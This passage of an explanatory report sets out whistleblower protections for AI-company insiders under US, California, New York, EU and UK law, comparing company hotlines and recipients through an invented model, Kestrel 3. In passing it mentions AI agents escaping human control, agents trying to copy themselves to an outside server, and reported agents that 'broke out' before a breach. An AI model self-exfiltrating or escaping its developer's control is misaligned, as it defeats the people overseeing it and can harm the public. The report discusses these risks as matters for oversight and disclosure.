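Showing that the conduct looks like fraud is harder. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Ronnie v. Office Depot, LLC* (2023), a financial analyst found that the company was using the wrong sales data to measure the benefit of closing shops, an error he alleged inflated the figure by 30% to 55%. He reported this and a second error within days, and later sent his supervisors a detailed breakdown of the second. They repeatedly asked him to find its cause, then fired him for failing to. The court ruled against him because he could only speculate that the company had manipulated the figures on purpose. He had testified that he was not claiming the company used the wrong data intentionally. He also had not shown that the error was material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. An AI insider's exact account of a botched test could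 fail for the same reasons.

### One testing failure under each law

Kestrel 3, the invented model from the earlier example, can show how far apart these tests are. Suppose that three insiders describe the same failure:

- **General:** "The company rushes its safety tests."
- **Half-specific:** "The company never ran the biological-weapons tests on the version of Kestrel 3 that it sold."
- **Fully specific:** "Kestrel 3 went on sale on 9 June. The company had run the biological-weapons tests only on an earlier version. That version scored 5 points below the level at which our safety framework requires extra safeguards, and each of the last three rounds of training had added 3 to 8 points. I read the results on 30 May."

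The likely outcomes below are estimates. The middle column applies the wording of the federal employees' law, whoever the insider works for.

| Sentence | UK, section 43B | "Substantial and specific danger" | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Half-specific | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably fails | Probably fails |
| Fully specific | Probably passes | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably fails without a link to investors |

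The general sentence is the AI version of "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements", and the courts discussed here would probably not accept it on its own.

In Britain, the half-specific sentence gives a fact that a manager can check but doesn't explain why anybody is in danger. A tribunal might infer the danger from the words "biological weapons", or it might decide that a missing test shows nothing about the model. The test scores in the fully specific sentence largely explain the danger, though the company could still reply that a model near a threshold is not "likely" to endanger anyone. The insider could also allege that the company breached a legal obligation, but only if some law makes its promise to test binding.

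Under the danger test, the half-specific sentence is stronger than its length suggests, because the Senate's example of the reactor engineer is also a short claim about one inadequate system. But the sentence contains nothing about how likely the harm is or when it might occur. The fully specific sentence establishes that the model is already on sale and may be more capable than the test results indicate. A judge might still call the harm speculative, since it depends on a customer wanting to make a weapon and succeeding. If the company's logs showed a customer already getting dangerous help, the case would look much more like the accidents on the parkway.

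Under the *Platone* test for Sarbanes-Oxley claims, even the fully specific sentence would probably have failed, however many dates and scores it included, because it concerns safety and has no stated connection to fraud. Since *Sylvester*, the insider has not had to mention fraud, but must reasonably believe that the company is committing one of the offences listed in the statute. Adding one fact could make that belief much easier to defend: "The annual report told investors that we test every version we release, and the executive who approved that line had seen the results." Sylvester and Neuschafer could make a similar connection, because Parexel had told its shareholders that it strictly followed the standards for clinical trials.

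### When the harm is severe, uncertain and years away

Suppose a researcher warns that AI agents trained by current methods could escape human control within ten years and kill a great many people. The harm would be extremely severe, but the researcher can't show that it is likely, and it isn't imminent. The warning therefore scores high on one of the three *Chambers* factors and low on the other two.

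The danger has to be both substantial and specific, so extreme severity does not obviously make up for low probability. Suppose one employee discloses a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths in ten years' time, and another discloses a 50% chance of two deaths next month. A risk analyst would normally multiply the size of each harm by its probability, giving expected losses of 100 lives and one life, and would probably worry more about the first danger. But the second employee would have the stronger legal claim. The Federal Circuit described its factors as guides, which leaves a judge some room, but it also wrote that a disclosure should not enjoy protection if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions".

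The reactor engineer's case suggests a way round this. A reactor with a weak cooling system may run for years without an accident, but the Senate committee still thought the engineer deserved protection, presumably because the defect already existed and its possible consequences were obvious. The Federal Circuit listed similar cases in 2010. In one, an employee at an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to give safety management to people without the right training, and the court allowed her case to proceed although the plan was only a proposal. In another, the Board protected the complaint of a body armour designer who warned that soldiers faced mines far more powerful than the armour he had been asked to design could withstand.

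An AI insider can borrow this approach by reporting the failed safeguard first and the feared catastrophe second. "The monitor on our agents was off for two weeks" describes something that has already happened. The analogy is imperfect because engineers understand how a cooling failure becomes a meltdown, while AI researchers disagree about whether or how a gap in monitoring would lead to mass deaths. The insider has to provide evidence for that link, such as a test in which the same agents tried to copy themselves to an outside server.

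This doesn't help a researcher who thinks that no adequate safeguard exists anywhere. In that case, no safeguard has failed, and the company may have kept all its promises. A judge would see the warning as much like the complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency should do more.

### How demanding the threshold should be

The main reason for a demanding threshold is that almost every decision at an AI company trades some safety for speed or money. The Federal Circuit made the same point about policing, where any funding choice could be said to create a risk to the public. If the law protected every such objection, a researcher who lost an argument about a release date could present it as whistleblowing, and judges would end up reviewing release dates. The statute covering federal employees, as quoted in *Turner v. Good*, excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless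 the employee reasonably believes that they reveal a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger. The Eleventh Circuit said it was trying to balance protecting employees from retaliation against protecting employers from baseless allegations.

On the other hand, the earliest warnings are also the least certain. Chambers's statement about the parkway met the threshold easily because the accidents had already happened. Waiting for accidents is tolerable with traffic, since a warning after ten crashes can still prevent the eleventh, but after a catastrophe there may be nothing left to prevent. Littleton Chambers (2020) describes whistleblowers as an "early warning system", which is of little use if people have to wait for proof of harm. A high threshold also forces insiders to guess how a judge will rate a probability that experts can't agree on. Many cautious people would keep quiet,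 and their judgement may be the most valuable.

A high threshold is easier to justify for vague complaints than for unlikely harms. A vague complaint wastes the recipient's time because nobody can check it. A tester with records showing a 1% chance of disaster gives the recipient plenty to check, but a strict reading of the *Chambers* factors could leave that tester unprotected. It would be better to require precise facts about a present failure and to accept a lower probability as the possible harm grows. British law partly does this by emphasizing factual content, but it still requires a future danger to be "likely".

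A drawback of such a rule is that companies would have to keep employing people whose warnings turned out to be wrong, including some who had exaggerated the stakes to gain protection. Because anyone can write that a model might kill millions, courts would also need evidence of severity, such as test results and a plausible account of how the failure could cause those deaths.

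## Checking which laws protect the disclosure

Before making a disclosure, an insider needs to know whether a law forbids the company from punishing them for it. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Tech Policy Press points out, so protection depends on where the insider works, what their job is, whom they tell and whether the company has broken a rule.

All the laws below forgive an honest and reasonable mistake. They differ on almost everything else.

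| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, some colleagues | Yes |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Any employee | Any breach of law | Any government agency, a manager, a colleague who can investigate | Yes |
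| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A manager or a public body | Yes |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law, a neglected danger, weak security | Regulators, police, Congress, a manager | No, a bill |
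| EU, Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, a national authority, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Yes |
| US, Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, a manager | Yes |
| US, Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC | Yes |

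### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that pass the law's computing threshold, whatever their revenue. Its new protection applies only to their "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Nobody yet knows how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the incidents listed in the law include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if it leads to a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security might therefore be protected, but on a narrow reading only the team that handles catastrophic risks would be. Contractors are not protected unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

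A covered employee can report a danger to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law, which was new in California. But the danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a "catastrophic risk", and that term is narrow in two ways. One is the threshold mentioned earlier, of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The other is the cause. The model must do one of three things:

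- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature also excluded lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

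These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. A chatbot that encourages suicide could contribute to hundreds of deaths in a year, but the deaths would come from separate incidents. If a criminal directs a model to attack hospitals, a human is in charge of the attack, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law would not apply however many people died. To be protected, an OpenAI risk assessor who had foreseen the July break-in at Hugging Face would have needed reasonable grounds to expect an incident of that kind to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

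A covered employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, and here the size of the harm is irrelevant.

Under the law's text, a covered employee may report a danger or a breach, and the danger can lie entirely in the future. The text therefore doesn't support the claim by San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the law in December 2025, that the law usually protects staff only after somebody has been hurt. Most of the "critical safety incidents" the law lists do involve actual harm, but the list determines which employees are covered and what the company must tell the state, not what employees may report. The newspaper makes a stronger criticism by quoting Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who says a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk would pass the threshold. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but a cautious engineer who can't tell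 whether a failure would injure 30 people or 300 may well say nothing.

SB 53 also limits who can receive the disclosure: the Attorney General, "a federal authority", anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and which Attorney General the law means. The statute doesn't settle the first question. The second is easier, because the same Attorney General must send California's legislature a yearly summary of these reports starting in 2027, which points to the state's Attorney General.

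Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made the disclosure monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share each disclosure and its response with its officers and directors, except any accused in it. This would have helped at OpenAI in 2022, when a director learned about an unapproved test of GPT-4 from a chance conversation.

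An insider needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but SB 53's ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone with an honest hunch can therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the company may find it easy to identify them, because so few people can use the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying.

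SB 53 gives an insider who sues some advantages. They must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Plaintiffs who win can recover their lawyers' fees. But Luskin points out that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages and doesn't stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework.

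### How the bill lost its contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to the safety staff described above, according to San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, lists the removal of contractors alongside a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

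Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets. Three trade groups thought even the narrowed bill went too far. They argued that existing law protects reports of illegal conduct because illegality gives everybody a clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous.

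The trade groups have a point about what people can report, since "substantial" is a matter of judgement. But that doesn't explain why the law should exclude contractors, who can judge the same log as well as employees can. Protecting trade secrets is also a weak reason to exclude them, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to newspapers, and exempts the protected reports from California's public-records law. The trade groups also told legislators, wrongly, that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health.

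### Why the older California law still matters

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee, but only for reports of a suspected breach of law. SB 53 made it more useful to AI staff because a large developer can now break the law by breaking a promise in its framework, making a misleading statement about its compliance, or reporting an incident late. Any of the developer's employees can report these breaches under section 1102.5, even a recruiter who learned of one by accident, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

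The wording of a disclosure can determine whether the person making it is protected. Section 1102.5 does not protect an ordinary employee who says only "Kestrel 3 is dangerous", but it can protect one who says "The company released Kestrel 3 without the test that section 3 of its framework requires", because that statement reports a breach of state law.

Section 1102.5 also lets an employee report a breach to any government agency, including the state's emergency office, which is not on SB 53's own list of recipients. If the company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected disclosure, California law now presumes retaliation, and the company has to rebut that presumption.

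The section doesn't protect contractors. It is also less useful to employees of a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to have a framework it could breach.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general law fills much of the gap. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. It covers individual contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a serious danger to even one person can be enough. The main condition is that the insider must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for cases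 where the employer would destroy evidence.

California's law may be the strongest state law for a covered employee who wants an anonymous channel and monthly updates. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a commentary published by Bloomberg Government, called it the strongest among the states without that qualification. New York's older and more general law is better for most other people at an AI company.

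### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI, for instance by stealing it. An engineer who found a model's weights on a badly protected server could report the lapse without showing that anyone had taken them.

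An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Courts have already interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for federal employees, as the previous section described, but the words about failing to respond are new. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an insider might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. If the bill passes in this form, it will become much more important for a disclosure to record how management responded.

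Insiders could take these matters to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An insider who won would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not insist on arbitration first.

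Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several gaps. It covers only breaches of federal law, although the states have written most of the rules for frontier AI. To be protected, an engineer who reported that a company had ignored its SB 53 framework would also have to show that the company had neglected a danger. The bill also doesn't clearly cover people who test a developer's models for an outside organisation under a partnership, if the developer pays neither them nor their employer. These evaluators may be the first to notice that a company has published only its flattering results.

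The bill also has no provision protecting disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling such protection unprecedented in the United States, because Teresa Chambers won it for one of her remarks to the Washington Post under the law for federal employees. But they are right that, for private companies, the usual statutes protect only disclosures to officials and managers.

S. 1792 went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it there in July 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also filed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which gives them a second route into law. The defence bill often becomes law only in December, so an insider should check whether the final text kept the amendment.

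A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. It includes whistleblower protections but could also take some away. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could displace the states' frontier laws. If California's duty to follow a framework disappeared, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but employees would have one fewer breach to report. On 23 July, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the draft's oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill had not become law by early December.

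### Europe since August 2026

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that each member state must write into its own law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to cover reports of breaches of that Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the date for whistleblower protection.

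The AI Office opened its reporting tool that same month. For more than eight months afterward, people could report breaches of the AI Act through an official channel without being sure the law would protect them. They were most likely to be protected if the breach also fell under a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The directive covers a much wider group than any of the American laws. Employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, directors, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of subcontractors can all use it, including after they leave. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of the disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 does not protect relatives, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

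The directive is more restrictive about what is reported than about who reports it. To be protected, an insider has to report a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that technically complies with a rule but defeats its purpose. The AI Act makes this condition easier to meet because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an insider can often describe a danger as a failure to do so.

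An insider who knows about a failure in an unreleased model may have no breach to report. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of its recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may also fall outside it.

Insiders can report directly to a national authority or to the AI Office without telling their employer first. They keep their protection if they go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can also go public without reporting to an authority first if they have reasonable grounds to think that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because an official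 is colluding with the company.

If the company then dismisses the insider, it has to prove that it had another reason. National law sets the compensation, so the value of a claim varies by country.

### Securities law, and what a share listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies and of subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. It covers Google DeepMind's American employees because Alphabet is listed. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Employees of an unlisted AI company generally have no claim under it.

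A listing therefore changes an insider's position considerably. Coverage starts when the company's registration with the SEC takes effect, not when it announces its plans to list. From then on, the company must also make regular public statements about its business and risks. A false statement about testing could supply the link to investors that the Kestrel 3 disclosure lacked in the previous section.

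Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Its remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. The National Law Review notes that an employee can take the claim to a jury even after signing an arbitration agreement. But the employee has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, direct access to a federal court and a much longer time limit than the 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. It can also apply to unlisted companies, because they too can defraud investors. But its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations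 to senior management. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but he had missed its deadline.

To be protected by Dodd-Frank, an insider who suspects that an AI company is misleading investors must report to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates. An email to the chief executive is therefore not enough to secure both kinds of protection.

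### Three insiders at one company

To see how these laws work together, suppose the maker of Kestrel 3, the invented model, is a large developer with no listed shares that sells the model in California and Europe. Ana assesses biological-weapons risks in its San Francisco office, and Ben trains models in the same office. Clara, a self-employed contractor in Berlin, tests the models remotely.

Each of them has reasonable grounds for what they report. In all but the last row of the table, Ana and Ben go to California's Attorney General and Clara goes to the AI Office. The results are estimates, since courts have barely begun to apply these laws to AI.

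| Disclosure | Ana, risk assessor | Ben, training researcher | Clara, Berlin contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a weapons test that its framework promised | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| The company kept its promises, but Kestrel 3 gives expert help with biological weapons | Probably protected | Probably unprotected | Uncertain |
| The company kept its promises, but a failure could kill about 20 people | Unprotected | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
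| The company turned off a monitor that its framework required on an internal model | Protected | Protected | Uncertain |
| Any of these, told first to a newspaper | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected only in special circumstances |

Ben's legal position is weakest on the biological-weapons danger. He may know more than Ana about what the latest round of training did to the model, but assessing that risk isn't his job, so SB 53's protection for reporting a danger probably doesn't cover him. If he told Ana and she reported it, she would probably be protected, but he would not be protected for telling her, because he would be passing on a danger rather than a breach.

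Ben should therefore look for a rule the company may have broken. If the framework requires extra safeguards at this level of danger and the company hasn't added them, he can report that breach and be protected by section 1102.5. The same applies if the company has publicly said that the model can't help with weapons. If he finds no such breach, he might still sue under California's judge-made rule against dismissals that offend public policy. Luskin thinks this rule gives AI employees significant rights, but the courts require the policy to rest on a constitution, statute or regulation, so Ben would need to find one. If he worked in a New York office, the danger alone would probably be enough to protect his disclosure.

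Ana loses her protection when the expected harm falls below the threshold. A failure that could kill 20 people would alarm any regulator in another industry, but it isn't catastrophic under SB 53, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect her if nobody has broken a law.

Neither Californian statute protects Clara, because she is a contractor. Her European protection is strongest if she reports a skipped test on a released model, because skipping it probably breaches the duty to evaluate the model. Her protection for reporting the biological-weapons danger is less certain, because she would have to argue that the company has not done enough to reduce the risk. With the internal model, she may have no breach of the AI Act to report.

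Germany implemented the directive through a 2023 statute that lists the areas of law it covers, so she needs a lawyer to confirm that the breach she has in mind falls within one of them. She also needs to check whether her contract specifies Californian law, because the company may then argue that German protections do not apply.

If S. 1792 were in force as Grassley introduced it, Ben would gain the most. He could report the biological-weapons danger to a regulator or a senator if the company had failed to respond to it appropriately. Ana could report the danger to 20 people on the same condition. The bill also covers independent contractors, but a court might decide it doesn't cover someone working in Berlin.

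A stock market listing would help Ana and Ben only if they could connect the failure to something the company had told investors. It probably wouldn't help Clara, because American courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation to people who work abroad.

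## Choosing whom to tell, and what to do when nobody answers

The law usually allows an insider to choose among several recipients, and most insiders start with someone inside the lab. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection of cases tried internal channels before going outside. This order makes sense because each step outwards is harder to undo. An engineer can drop an informal question to a manager but can't withdraw a newspaper story. But the people nearest to a problem often have the most to lose by admitting it.

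The entries in this table are general judgements, and a particular manager or reporter may be much better or worse.

| Recipient | What they can do | Technical detail they can use | How well they keep secrets | What the insider may lose by going there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the fault or pass it up | All of it | Company secrets stay inside, but the manager knows who spoke | Anonymity |
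| Hotline or safety committee | Review the concern and advise leaders | Most of it, if safety staff read it | Well, unless few people knew the facts | Time, and the advantage of surprise |
| Board | Overrule the chief executive | A one-page summary | Fairly well, though directors may question executives | The goodwill of the managers passed over |
| Outside evaluator | Judge the evidence and press the company | All of it | Well, but often under a contract with the company | Legal protection, and perhaps the job |
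| Regulator | Demand records and seek penalties | A good deal, if it has specialists | Usually well | A quick, quiet repair |
| Legislator | Ask questions in public and change the law | Little without an explanation | It varies by office | Control over timing |
| Journalist | Publish, and find other witnesses | Some, with help | Well for names, but the facts are for printing | Legal protection, in most of the United States |
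| The public | Put pressure on everyone above | Little | Not at all | Any chance of taking it back |

### Managers, committees and directors

A manager is a good person to tell about a mistake, but a poor choice if the problem is a decision the manager made. If someone switched off a monitor by accident, the manager can have it running again within the hour. If the manager ordered it off to meet a deadline, the main thing they will learn from the insider's email is who noticed. Before writing, the insider should find out who made the decision and choose a recipient who doesn't report to that person.

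Safety committees understand test results but may have no power to act on them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is a panel of the company's safety leaders that makes recommendations to executives. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above it and oversees safety and security.

Directors can overrule a chief executive, but only on matters they know about and understand. OpenAI staff were raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The staff argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because anybody with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some came to believe that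 management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. A director could have tested the staff's complaint years earlier by asking how many people could open a given project's files, but a director told only that security is lax may not know to ask that.

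Reporting internally also carries a personal risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that 75% of the people behind successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. The 95% figure is high partly because so many people report internally first.

The two figures describe different groups, so combining them gives only a rough comparison. If they described the same 100 insiders, and 20 of those suffered retaliation, then 19 of the 75 who started inside would have suffered it, against 1 of the 25 who started outside. The risk would be about six times as high for those who started inside, but the true ratio could be well above or below six. Some difference is likely, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

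### What company policies promise

OpenAI has published the fullest policy of the five companies compared here. It opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. In the policy dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, and that staff can answer follow-up questions through the line without giving their names. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a person from colleagues, against anyone who reasonably believes what they report. Contractors can also use the policy, and staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

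OpenAI handles a report according to which of two categories it falls into. If it is "misconduct", investigators collect documents and interview people. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It warns that it may not be able to investigate a report that is too vague.

If the report is an "AI safety concern", OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts on whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's committee, or conclude that the matter was a business decision that the right people have already made. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing it.

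An insider's choice of words could therefore affect whether anyone investigates. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts breaking a law on AI safety as misconduct. Since California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, an insider who knows of a skipped test can write, "This breaches section 3 of the framework, and therefore SB 53. I am reporting it as misconduct." The Compliance team might still treat it as a safety concern, but it would have to explain why.

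AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and finds that it significantly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the improvements, although they appear only in the part about misconduct. It also found that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, describes no appeal, and gives no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy also doesn't make clear whether an employee could enforce its promises in court.

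Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside supplier's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Both are senior executives, so this route suits reports about a fault lower down better than reports about a decision made at the top. Anthropic treats these reports as protected from retaliation, and it was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to reviewing how well its channel works.

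Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies when AIWI wrote its assessment in January 2026, so outsiders can't check what they promise on anonymity, investigation, feedback or retaliation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI said it has a policy but keeps it private. Meta was the only one of five American companies that didn't answer the survey, according to Fortune (2025). In the same article, Max Tegmark of the institute named Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. AIWI is more critical of Google, noting in *AI Companies* that it came in the bottom three when researchers compared the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

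AIWI's scorecard rates only how much a company reveals about its whistleblowing system, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades governance and accountability as a whole. The scorecard counts only OpenAI's policy as public, and gives no company credit for publishing results, such as how many reports it received or how many whistleblowers later left. In July 2026 the index gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, and no other company got more than a D+. An insider can't tell from either score whether a particular hotline is safe to use.

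One practical benefit of publishing a policy is that employees can read it without asking for it. In AIWI's survey of insiders, one person who didn't know their company's procedures wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically heard about anyone who took the training on internal whistleblowing.

### Recipients outside the company

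Unlike most outsiders, an evaluator such as METR can understand a raw log in minutes. But evaluators usually work with a company's permission, and the company decides what they may see. An insider who tells them more than the company has approved may breach a contract. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October followed a dispute of this kind. Before sending anything, the insider should find out what the company has authorised the evaluator to receive.

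Regulators and state attorneys general can demand documents that a company would rather withhold. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal records (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). These officials acted after the harm had become public. An insider can help them act earlier by naming the records to ask for, but officials move slowly and may not tell the insider what they are doing.

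A single member of Congress can write to a company or ask about the problem at a hearing, while a committee can compel testimony. Legislators are most useful when a dangerous practice is legal and stopping it requires a new law. They also have their own reasons for choosing when to raise a subject, so an insider who needs a problem fixed quietly within days may instead get a press release a month later.

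Reporters can publish within days and can find other witnesses. They also normally ask the company for comment before publishing, which gives it a chance to look for the source. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. One of those cases concerned a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had built to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents and work out who had seen the information. OpenAI's reporting policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so a colleague could use the hotline to report the source.

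Few of the people who read a public post can check it. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This general statement of concern may inform a debate, but no official could open a case with it. A more specific post might do damage by revealing a security hole to attackers before the company had closed it.

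Insiders don't have to approach these recipients in order. They have good reason to skip the company if the person responsible for the fault controls the hotline, if somebody might destroy the records, or if people could be hurt before an internal review ends.

### Getting advice without revealing secrets

The best person to consult first is a lawyer who represents the insider, not the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group quoted by AIWI, warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and are "not obligated to report those complaints to the government". It therefore generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. That advice seems too broad for an ordinary mistake that a manager could fix in an hour, but it is sensible for an accusation against an executive.

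AIWI runs a Contact Hub that directs insiders to specialised non-profits and to lawyers who work without charge, and it offers Defense Grants towards other costs. A first conversation needs no secrets. The insider can ask:

> *Illustration:* I work in California as a safety researcher and have signed a confidentiality agreement. My employer may have broken a published promise about testing. Whom can I tell without losing my legal protection, and could the company take back my shares?

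A lawyer can say a lot in response to this question, even though it leaves out the model, the test and the result. Contracts matter as much as statutes here, because severance and share agreements sometimes let a company take back what it has paid.

Technical questions need a different adviser, such as the outside experts who answer anonymous questions through AIWI's *Third Opinion* service. Asking friends at rival laboratories is riskier, because they have no duty to keep the question to themselves and, in a small field, may immediately guess what it is about.

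### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

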